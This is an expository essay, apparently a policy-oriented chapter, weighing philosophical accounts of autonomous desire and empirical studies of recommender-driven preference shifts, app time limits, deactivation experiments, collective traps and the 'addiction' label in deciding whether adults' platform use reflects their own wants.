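To decide whether a desire is a person's own, philosophers have looked at how the person regards it, because the desire's origin doesn't settle the question. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. Wishing one did not want to scroll is a desire of the second kind, also called a second-order preference.

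Frankfurt explained the difference with drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act. When he gives in, he can fairly say that a force other than his own made him do it. The addict Frankfurt calls a wanton doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Rostbøll explains that the question of whether this addict's will is free therefore does not arise. The willing addict is glad of his craving. Scanlon points out that, for Frankfurt, this addict takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

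Three people who scroll until one in the morning could differ in the same way, even if their viewing records are identical. One hates that she wants to, one has never thought about it, and one looks forward to it all day.

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, uses Frankfurt's idea to defend advertisers. He argues that a desire is his own if he accepts it, even if it is new. A television commercial for hair dye suddenly makes him want to look young again, but his taste for Satie's music was once new too, and it was his own from the moment it struck him. He disowns his urge to buy a certain steak sauce, which an irritating commercial drilled into him, but he accepts most of the desires he picks up from advertising. As evidence, he says he often buys the same products again without regret.

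Arrington also defines control. One person controls another's behaviour if he intends the other to act in a certain way, his intention causes the act, and he intends to ensure that *all* the necessary conditions of the act are met. Advertisers usually fail the last requirement, because they rely on desires buyers already have, such as the desire for youth or adventure.

Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, answered that Arrington defines control too narrowly. In his example, an evil genius puts electrodes in your brain to make you dance a jig. He links the jig to your desire for power, and you dance, believing that you enjoy dancing. On Arrington's definition he doesn't control you, because he used a desire you already had. By the same definition, a recommender that kept lonely people online by using their loneliness wouldn't control them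 as long as it hadn't made them lonely.

Crisp also denies that repeat purchases show that buyers approve of the way an advertisement persuaded them. If it works well enough, they will keep buying without knowing why. He thinks most of us have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason. We accept manipulation from a skilled actor, whose hidden technique is part of what we came for, but we would repudiate a desire that a seller planted in us.

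What about someone who says she has no such second-order desire? Crisp suggests that she ought to have it, and that its absence may itself be evidence of profound manipulation. That goes too far. If a user's complaint counts against the platform and her contentment counts against it too, then nothing she says could ever count in its favour. (Crisp and Arrington both also relied on the story of a New Jersey cinema that sold more ice cream by flashing hidden messages on the screen. The researcher behind it faced accusations of falsifying the data, and nobody has replicated the result.)

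Aylsworth (2020), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, takes a position between the two, using a test by the philosopher John Christman that looks at how a desire developed. A desire is autonomous if

1. the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it,
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she did not resist, and
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

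Aylsworth compares two hypothetical social media users. Maya's feed maximises her time on the site, and it has learned to show her stories and advertisements that play on fears she isn't aware of. She buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told his site that he wants to read a wider range of opinion, but he keeps returning to the same few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that subtly connect broad reading with sex appeal, and he starts to read more widely. Both sites influenced their users through unconscious desires. Maya would object if she found out how the site had influenced her, while Ricardo might laugh and carry on.

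Christman's test is the most useful of these for a legislator because it lets the user decide without treating her present wants as final. Someone could explain to the man with autoplay that viewers watch more when they don't have to decide, and show him how much longer he now watches in the evening. By this test, the want is his own if he doesn't mind and leaves autoplay on, but was at least partly the company's if he is appalled and turns it off.

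Aylsworth uses Richard Lippke's work to discuss a weak point in the test. Lippke argues that advertising sells a whole way of life along with the products, so it also produces people's second-order approval. Christman's second condition covers such cases in principle, but someone still has to show that the person's reflection was impaired. Growing up surrounded by advertisements isn't enough to show this, since the critic grew up with them too.

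### When the seller learns from each customer

Hayek's argument relies on rival sellers and the example of friends to dilute any one producer's influence. Both still do this on a platform, but less effectively. One app can fill an evening, and friends can't easily offset the influence of a feed they never see. An advertiser in 1961 also had to wait for sales figures, whereas a recommender system records a response to nearly every item and can change the next one.

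A recommender can have an incentive to change what people want. In an invented example, a user watches 10 minutes a session if the app shows her cooking videos and 8 minutes if it shows her outrage videos. Her interest in cooking stays the same, but each session of outrage videos increases her interest in them and adds 3 minutes to the next.

| Minutes watched | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Total |
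|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Always outrage | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 70 |

A system that plans only one session ahead compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows cooking. It makes the same comparison every time, so it ends with 50 minutes. A system that plans over all five sessions shows outrage, which gives up 2 minutes at the start but ends with 70. Planning over three sessions is enough for outrage to win, by 33 minutes to 30, though over two it still loses, by 19 to 20.

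The short-sighted system, which looks only one step ahead, isn't entirely safe either. Suppose it shows her outrage once by accident, perhaps because of a big news story. At the next session she would watch 11 minutes of outrage or 10 of cooking, so the system will now choose outrage and keep choosing it.

By the sixth session, she would watch 23 minutes of outrage if the app offered it, but only 10 minutes of cooking. Anyone who judged her wants by her behaviour would say she prefers outrage by a wide margin, and the company could truthfully say it was giving her what she wants.

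This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed. The example assumes that outrage grows on people, so it can't be evidence that it does. Real viewing records would be harder to interpret. If someone's minutes went from 8 to 11 to 14, she might have come to like outrage more, or the system might have gotten better at finding the sort of outrage she had always liked.

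### Distance from what?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a four-step method for companies to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it.

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked.
2. Train a model to guess from each person's record what that person wants now. Nobody can observe wants directly, so the researchers assume a rule that connects wants to choices (the more people value an item, the likelier they are to pick it) and adjust the model until its guesses predict the choices that people actually made.
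3. Let the new recommender loose on the model. It offers a list, the model picks an item as the person would, the guess about the person's wants changes a little, and the process repeats.
4. Compare where the wants end up with a path that the researchers regard as safe.

The researchers take the items a person chose under the new recommender and value them twice, once by the wants the person now has and once by the wants the person would have had on the safe path. They add up the differences over all the sessions to get the distance between the two paths. A large distance means that the feed looks good mainly when judged by the wants it has produced. They can then train the recommender to increase engagement while keeping this distance small.

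Carroll and colleagues tried two versions of the safe path. In one, people keep the wants they started with. In the other, people's wants develop as they would under a recommender that shows items at random. The researchers would have preferred to use the wants of someone who could see and take in everything available, but no such person exists, and a random feed at least removes the recommender's influence.

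The choice between these baselines can reverse the conclusion, as the cooking example shows. Suppose a random feed shows outrage in half of the sessions, so her taste for it grows by an average of 1.5 minutes a session. The value of each feed then depends on whose wants we use to measure it.

| Valued by | Five sessions of outrage | Five sessions of cooking |
|---|---|---|
| The wants the feed produces | 8 + 11 + 14 + 17 + 20 = 70 | 50 |
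| The wants she started with | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 40 | 50 |
| The wants a random feed would produce | 8 + 9.5 + 11 + 12.5 + 14 = 55 | 50 |

The app should have shown her cooking if we judge by the wants she started with, but outrage if we judge by the wants she would have developed under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues add the three scores with equal weight, which here would favor outrage by 165 to 150, so the choice of weights also matters.

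An engineer cannot determine from data alone which row to use. Choosing the second row means treating every change in a person as suspect, even when a man learns to love opera. An engineer who chooses the third accepts as legitimate whatever people would come to like in a jumble of videos, even if half of the jumble is outrage. Each choice expresses a view about which influences on a person are acceptable, and a legislator who wrote one into law would impose that view on everybody. Carroll and colleagues call their first baseline very crude and present the whole scheme as a cautious starting point, because it will also flag some harmless shifts.

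Their results come entirely from simulated users. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes behave more predictably and are therefore easier to keep engaged. A recommender that planned ahead shifted users strongly towards one of these tastes, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The planner produced 7.49 units of engagement against 5.71 for the short-sighted system, but its feed scored −0.08 against 1.99 when judged by the wants that users started with. Training the planner with the penalty raised that score to 6.21 and cut engagement to 5.28. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept willingly.

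Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that real settings may differ. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Shifts that people welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think any baseline of this sort is inadequate. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender changed his taste by showing him a stream of mushroom recipes, he would be grateful. Someone else might undergo the same sort of shift towards gambling videos and hate it. A measure of distance can't distinguish these two cases, so Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to learn users' second-order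 preferences, which they call meta-preferences.

They add that people care about *how* their preferences change. Most of us are happy to acquire a taste by reading or practising, but less happy to find that somebody else arranged it. This is close to Christman's test, and it suggests asking users as a practical remedy. A platform could warn people how a run of videos tends to affect viewers, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show a user what the system has inferred about her and let her correct it. If she watched three 1970s musicals because her mother was visiting, she could say so before her feed filled with them.

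Asking people has its own difficulties. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could shift second-order preferences too, and then satisfy them. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how hard they are to change. Second-order preferences also aren't necessarily more authentic. A man who enjoys soap operas may wish he didn't only because his brother sneers at them, in which case the enjoyment is more his own than the wish is. On Frankfurt's approach, one can also always ask whether a person approves of his second-order preference, and then whether he approves of that approval.

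The libertarian can accept most of this. Second-order preferences belong to the user, and a company that asked about them would respect her more than one that only measured her time on the platform. The libertarian objects when someone else claims to know those preferences without asking her.

### What has happened to real users

The simulations date from 2022 and earlier, and researchers have since run much larger experiments on live platforms. These suggest that people's tastes are harder to change than those of simulated users, although none tests the idea perfectly.

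Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used something close to Carroll's random baseline. A video platform in India with about 200 million users replaced its personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million of them, and Kalra compared these users with 6 million whose feeds stayed the same. The study focused on "toxic" posts, chiefly abuse of India's Muslim minority. Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group.

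Users' taste for toxic posts mostly persisted, though it should have faded if the ranked feed had been keeping it alive. People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they became 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Those who had seen very little toxic material before the experiment now saw more, about 13 posts a month instead of 10, but did not share more. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points.

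Kalra's evidence supports the claim that a month without personalised ranking hardly changes people's tastes, but not the broader conclusion that fixed tastes drive most of what people do online. As in the 2020 Facebook experiments, everyone had used a ranked feed beforehand, so its earlier effects could have persisted. Some of the most affected users also moved to other apps, where they may have found the same material. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, but that figure comes from a model that assumes fixed preferences.

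The experiment also shows that a random feed is a poor stand-in for the free development of wants. Total time on the platform fell by 35%, so people evidently didn't see random posts as a chance to learn what they really liked. A baseline built on random feeds therefore describes a service that many of them would abandon.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment by a large short-video platform that wanted to encourage users to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, the platform gave a higher ranking to short videos of celebrities urging viewers to get some rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

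Luo and colleagues explain this as a discovery. The recommender had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that they liked them. The campaign forced the system to show these users more celebrity videos, they watched, and the system went on to recommend more of that kind. On this account, the users already wanted such videos and the campaign only revealed it, as Rothbard would have predicted.

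That may well be right, and Luo and colleagues support it by tracing how the mix of videos in people's feeds changed afterwards. But the experiment directly measured what the platform showed and how long people watched. We have to infer from those records whether the celebrity videos revealed a taste or helped to create one, as in the cooking example. Luo and colleagues also describe the change as a better match with users' true preferences. A viewer who was trying to get to sleep at three in the morning might disagree, and a system that learns from viewing time has no record of her intention.

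An older study, *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), examined whether users find it harder to change their tastes than they once did. It analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Roughly, this adds up the middling signals a user gives about a category, such as thrillers, while moving from unusually strong to unusually weak interest in it. The barrier rose over the twenty years among the 50,626 users whose ratings showed such a change. However, the data contain only ratings, not what Amazon recommended, and people who rate dozens of books are not typical customers. Rystrøm also doubts whether the measure captures the difficulty of changing one's mind. Given these limits, the result justifies little more than further investigation.

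The clearest shift observed so far was in the 2023 experiment on X, where the algorithmic feed slightly changed some users' views and had a more lasting effect on whom they followed. But nobody asked these users whether they minded the change in their views, and people usually don't mind being persuaded by a writer who is new to them.

Researchers have observed that ranking changes how long people watch, whom they follow and, slightly, what some of them think. Only simulations have shown a recommender cultivating a taste *because* that taste would keep people on the platform longer. The experiments on real users didn't test for this directly, and they were too short to show a shift that builds up over years. Companies could test for it by keeping a small group of new users on an unpersonalised feed for a year or two, then using their own records to compare what those users and others come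 to want.

### How much weight to give the user's answer

On this evidence, a legislator should presume that an adult's wants are the adult's own, however much a feed shaped them. Hayek's argument supports that presumption, and the experiments give no general reason to abandon it. A critic can rebut the presumption in a particular case by showing that people reject a want once they learn how they acquired it, or that something has damaged their ability to reflect on it.

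The law should therefore respect the choice of the man who turned autoplay back on, particularly if he was told plainly, when he did so, what the feature does and why the company likes it. His years of use before the rule should count for less, because nobody asked him what he wanted during that time and the feed may have helped to produce the hours he spent.

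## Measure whether adults want the use they make of platforms

An adult's wants can conflict even when they are all her own. When someone resolves to stop scrolling at ten and doesn't, the company's records show only that she kept scrolling. If the company cites her hours as proof that she values the feed, it is relying on revealed preference (what people do), while a critic who cites her resolution is relying on stated preference (what people say they want). Researchers have tried to find better evidence than either by studying what people will pay to restrain themselves, how they feel after weeks away, and what they would choose if everyone else left too.

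### Two selves and a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will put it somewhere else. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if she had been eating salad, but the host can't tell just from how much she ate whether she wants more.

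Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
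- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

On average she watches 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, and then p/(1 − p) more because she can't tear herself away. She gains v − W from each item in the first group and loses W on each in the second. So:

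- expected length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no moreishness, she watches ten items and gains 0.5 from each, for a total benefit of 5. The company can then change its videos in different ways.

| Videos on offer | Items watched | Her benefit |
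|---|---|---|
| Original videos (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Videos that interest her for longer (q = 0.929) | 14 | 7 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop watching (p = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises by 40% in both the second and third rows, so they look the same in the company's records. In the last row, a visit would leave her 4 units worse off, so she quits. Just before that point, she would be watching 15 items a session for no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when a company changes only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. They compare the sudden exit to that of heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

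The company in this model wants to make its users happy. It fails because it can see how long they stay but not how much they benefit, so a harmful feed doesn't prove that the company meant harm. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also more enjoyable, a little more moreishness can help users before it starts to hurt them. The effect of autoplay likewise depends on what it plays next.

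The model also gives libertarians some support. The reflective self opens the app only when she expects to gain, so users who keep coming back are better off with the app than without it, even if they stay too long. An app could leave its regular users worse off only if they misjudged what they would lose by a visit. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Rizzo and Whitman would call that a value judgement, and the equations can't justify it.

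Engagement sometimes rises because a platform gives people more of what they want. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which a better recommender raised the ratio of plays to visits by 0.47%. The paper attributes the rise to replacing some very popular titles with less famous ones that suited the particular viewer better. That seems closer to giving viewers what they want than to giving them what they find hard to resist, although a count of plays can't establish this by itself.

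### Letting people set their own limits

If people use an app more than they want to, some of them should be willing to limit their own access to it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this in a 2020 experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction*, and reviewed the results in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that measured their screen time. They tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and they call all of this social media, though browsing includes a lot else.

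One randomly chosen group could set daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the phone closed an app once its limit was reached. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group did it. Over twelve weeks, the group's average use was 22 minutes a day, or 16%, lower than the control group's. The reduction held steady throughout, so novelty probably doesn't explain it. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

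For three weeks, the researchers paid another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the payments. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using them 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using an app less now makes it easier to use it less later, which economists call habit formation.

Habits can be harmless, like exercising or calling one's mother, but they matter here because they magnify a self-control problem, the gap between how much a person uses a service and how much they planned or wish to use it. Unplanned use one evening strengthens the habit, which leads to more unplanned use later. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both parts of the experiment and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

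This 31% is the experiment's most quoted result and the one that depends most on assumptions. The limits that people actually chose removed less than half as many minutes. The model treats the plan a person makes in advance as the measure of what she wants, so the estimate is only as good as that assumption. Participants also varied widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked directly, about 42% wanted no change in their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

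The sample was not representative, though reweighting it to resemble the American population made the estimated problem larger. The experiment took place during the pandemic, before short videos spread to every major app. The surveys also guided people through choosing their limits, and fewer people would probably have set limits without that help.

### The libertarian readings

Libertarians have a good answer to the complaint that adults can't control their use of platforms, which is that most don't try. Nearly every phone and large platform offers time limits, and few people use them. Someone who says she wants to scroll less but won't spend two minutes setting a limit may not want to very much.

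The experiment makes this answer less convincing, because nearly everyone set limits once the tool was in front of them. Allcott and colleagues blame the low use of existing tools partly on companies that hide them in menus. The tools may also be too weak to be worth setting up. *SwitchTube* (2026) points out that Apple's Screen Time lets users easily ignore its limits, and that stricter tools generally reduce use more. But if a tool is too strict, people may regret the commitment and abandon the tool. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend a limit at once, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. A short wait might be enough if temptation fades quickly, because people then decide in a calmer state and can still continue if they want to.

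"A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, offers a deeper libertarian reply. It describes a person who knows that using something today will make her want it more tomorrow, and uses it anyway because she expects the pleasure to outweigh the harm. She is following her own plan, though her use may look compulsive to an outsider. On this view, heavy scrolling and strong habits aren't evidence of a mistake.

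The theory's predictions can be checked against the experiment. A rational addict has no reason to pay for a limit, since she can stop when she has had enough, yet many participants were willing to pay. The researchers also announced the $2.50 payments three weeks before they began, and a person who understood her own habit would have started cutting down immediately to make the money easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are instead inattentive to habit formation and only partly aware of their self-control problems. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones in future. The theory therefore doesn't describe everyone, though it may still be right about many of the people who wanted no change.

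Regret is weaker evidence of unwanted use than critics often assume. A man who watched comedy until midnight because he was miserable will feel tired the next morning, when the comfort has worn off. He may also give a survey the answer he thinks a sensible person should give. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites research by Reinecke and Hofmann in which more than half of all social media sessions conflicted with another important goal. But anyone who puts off the ironing has a conflict of that sort, and sometimes putting it off is the right choice.

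Demand for limits is better evidence because people decide beforehand and sometimes give up money. It is imperfect because someone who sets a limit in the morning doesn't feel how tired she will be that night. In the same 2020 survey, participants reported similar failings over exercise, diet and saving for retirement, and few people would infer from this that someone had manipulated them into exercising too little.

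### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

If people badly misjudge what platforms do for them, those who quit should feel noticeably better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, run in partnership with Meta before the 2020 American election. Meta's staff could not block publication, and the independent academics had the final say over the analysis. The study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone deactivated an account.

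Afterwards, participants reported how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the control group on an index of the three feelings. For Instagram the difference was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms, the improvement is roughly equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about 22% as large as that of the average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is about 15% as large.

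People who quit Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore compares using Facebook or Instagram with whatever else people do on their phones, and some of the replacements also have feeds designed to hold attention.

The averages may also hide larger effects on some people. The benefit of leaving Facebook appeared mainly in people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram mainly in women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the differences still need to be confirmed.

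Less than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and only those willing to leave the platform for $25 a week could take part. People who value a platform most would have refused, so the result is a poor guide to how a ban would affect them. Participants also knew what the researchers were studying, and the weeks before an election are unusually stressful, both of which may have affected the results.

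Smaller experiments have had mixed results. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) describes a review of 27 experiments that found an average effect indistinguishable from zero, a review of ten that also found no effect, and a review of 32 that found small benefits. A larger test may help. CSMaP's *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan to ask more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their screen time for two weeks, and to collect most of the data during 2026.

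Changing the feed while people stay on the platform has improved their mood even less. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings for six months and detected no effect on well-being. On present evidence, social media makes the average adult user slightly less happy, but the effect is too small to show by itself that most users are mistaken to use it.

### The price of giving up a platform

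*Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a representative survey of Americans in which the median Facebook user would want $99 to give up the platform for a month. Such figures add up to very large totals across all users. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

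The same researchers estimate that self-control problems on all social media cost American users about $20.3 billion a year, which is $4.62 per person every three weeks, or 22 cents a day. Someone can use a product more than she would like and still gain a great deal from it. A libertarian can fairly say that a legislator who considers only the wasted minutes ignores most of what people get from these services.

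But the median Facebook user in the same survey would pay only $5 a month to *use* the platform. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, but often only about twice as much, not twenty times. Sunstein suspects that some users regard social media as a "wasting time good", which they choose to use but consider worthless on reflection. He also thinks many low answers are protests against paying for something that has always been free. He notes that some wasted time is a way of relaxing, which people may gladly pay for. Neither figure reliably measures how much users benefit.

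In an earlier experiment led by Allcott, which Sunstein discusses, researchers paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks. The users became somewhat happier, less anxious and less depressed. Yet the median payment they said they would need to stay away for another month was still about $86, down from $100 before they left.

One explanation is that people didn't notice the improvement, or adjusted their first answer downwards. Another is that they wanted things that a happiness score leaves out. Those who left Facebook knew less about politics than those who stayed, and a user may accept a little more anxiety to follow the news or keep up with her cousins. If so, she understands her own interests better than a researcher who judges them by her happiness score. Sunstein calls his explanations speculative, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

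### When everyone else is there

Both the $99 and the $86 come from asking people about leaving by themselves while others stay. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measure is misleading for a product that people use because others do. Sunstein compares using such a product to going to a party on Saturday. You may want to go if your friends are going, since staying away could look like a snub, and still be delighted if the host cancelled. Being willing to pay for a taxi to the party doesn't show that you are glad it is happening.

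The researchers tested this on more than 1,000 American college students. They asked what each student would need in order to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else stayed. They then asked what it would take if the other participants at the same university were asked to leave too. Finally, they asked about a plan under which all the participants at the university would leave together, and students could name a sum they would need or a sum they would pay. The experimenters drew some amounts at random and carried out real offers on the basis of the answers, so students had a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for current users:

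| Four weeks off the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while others are asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user therefore went from wanting compensation to offering money, a change of $79. Under the joint plan, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform. Non-users wanted it gone even more. As a check, the researchers asked about Maps, a non-social app, and only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without it.

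Among users who wished for a joint exit, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram said they stayed mainly because they were afraid of missing out.

The full results are more mixed than the headline. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a month without it on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would have paid and 57% preferred a world without it. Students may have had different things in mind when they answered the two questions, since a month off shared with classmates is different from abolishing a platform forever. College students also depend on their classmates' social lives more than most adults do, and the size of the trap among older adults is unknown.

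The findings of Bursztyn and colleagues make it hard to treat high compensation figures as proof that platforms benefit their users. But the trap can arise from other users' free choices, as it does with the party, without a manipulative company or any weakness of will. Mill would ask whether those users have breached a duty to the people who feel left out, and it is hard to see what that duty would be. Feinberg's argument about duelling is more useful to the critic, since no student can arrange a joint exit alone. But a law that imposed a joint exit would also take TikTok away from the 40% of its users who didn't place a negative value on it. The test rule would do little about the trap, because everyone's friends would still be on the app the next day.

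### Asking people about the posts they see

People may be glad to be on a platform and still dislike what it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm picked for each of 806 American adults, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The tweets appeared in random order, and participants weren't told which list each came from.

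Users liked the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier.

Both sides can use these results. Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the algorithmic feed, and the small overall preference suggests that they spent at least some of that time on things they wanted. On politics, the algorithm did worse by users' standards than showing them the newest posts. A company that defends its political ranking as what people want would have to explain why users say otherwise.

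Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who get the feed they ask for may therefore hear less from those who disagree with them.

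The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they had to judge each tweet individually, though they would ordinarily have scrolled past many of them. The twenty tweets were also a tiny fraction of what the company could have shown. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied the same gap by having young American adults design news feeds for imagined people with particular values. It found that ranking by stated preference could usefully complement ranking by engagement. Participants thought platforms keep using engagement measures because these suit the platforms, not because they reflect what users value. This is good evidence of what users believe about companies, but it doesn't establish the companies' motives.

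### Is it addiction?

Critics often sum up such findings by calling feeds addictive. When the European Commission proposed rules against "addictive design" in November 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, objected to the whole category. ITIF (2026) said that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the features in question cause it. It also argued that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any engaging medium, from books to television.

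The first point is correct about the standard American manual of mental disorders, which recognises addiction to gambling but not to social media. Psychologists disagree about whether it should recognise both. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi on the dispute, mostly as it concerns young people. Some researchers think that loss of control, symptoms like withdrawal, and continued use despite harm are enough for a diagnosis. Others reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users aren't seriously impaired. Nesi thinks the word "addiction" may fit the small number of people who can't stop even though their use is damaging their lives, but not the vast majority.

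The economists reply that a person can have a self-control problem without a psychiatric diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and researchers can measure both without diagnosing anyone. Whether or not she is ill, a woman who pays to have her phone close an app at ten shows that she would otherwise expect to use it more than she wants to.

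They also answer the worry about books and television. They call a feature merely engaging if people choosing in advance would want it, even though it leads them to spend more time, and addictive if people would prefer not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. A gripping novel usually counts as engaging, because most readers want their next novel to be gripping too. Some novels and television would count as addictive for some people, but the test at least relies on the preferences of the people concerned.

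ITIF's remaining point is stronger than its point about diagnosis. The experiments on limits and deactivation changed access to whole apps and didn't test whether autoplay or endless scrolling caused the problem. Allcott and colleagues themselves say more research on the distinction between engaging and addictive features would be useful. They have shown that many adults use certain apps more than they planned, but a legislator who wants to blame a particular feature needs further evidence about it.

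The word "addiction" can also mislead legislators. Most people associate it with something like heroin, and a law based on that idea could treat the 22% of participants with almost no excess use as patients. "Self-control problem" is a less vivid term, but it doesn't go beyond what the experiments support.

### Telling regret from manipulation

None of the experiments on adults described here shows that a feature meets both of Pepp and colleagues' conditions for manipulation, which are that it bypasses people's rational decisions and exists partly because it does so. Overuse shows that people depart from their plans, but people also eat more cake than they planned to. An improvement in mood after quitting shows that a platform has a downside, but so do late nights with friends. The collective trap puts pressure on people, but the pressure comes mainly from other users, unless the company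 has designed features to make absence more painful. Milli and colleagues' study comes closest, because it found that the algorithm chose political tweets that users said they didn't want. But a ranking system could do this just because it predicts people's preferences badly.

A better experiment would separate the overuse that a feature causes from the overuse that would happen anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults say each morning how long they want to spend on a video app that evening, and the average answer is 30 minutes. The company randomly gives autoplay to half of them. Those without it watch for an average of 42 minutes, and those with it watch for 54. Autoplay therefore causes 12 of the 24 extra minutes in the second group. The other 12 would have happened without it, so regret about them is not evidence that autoplay manipulates people.

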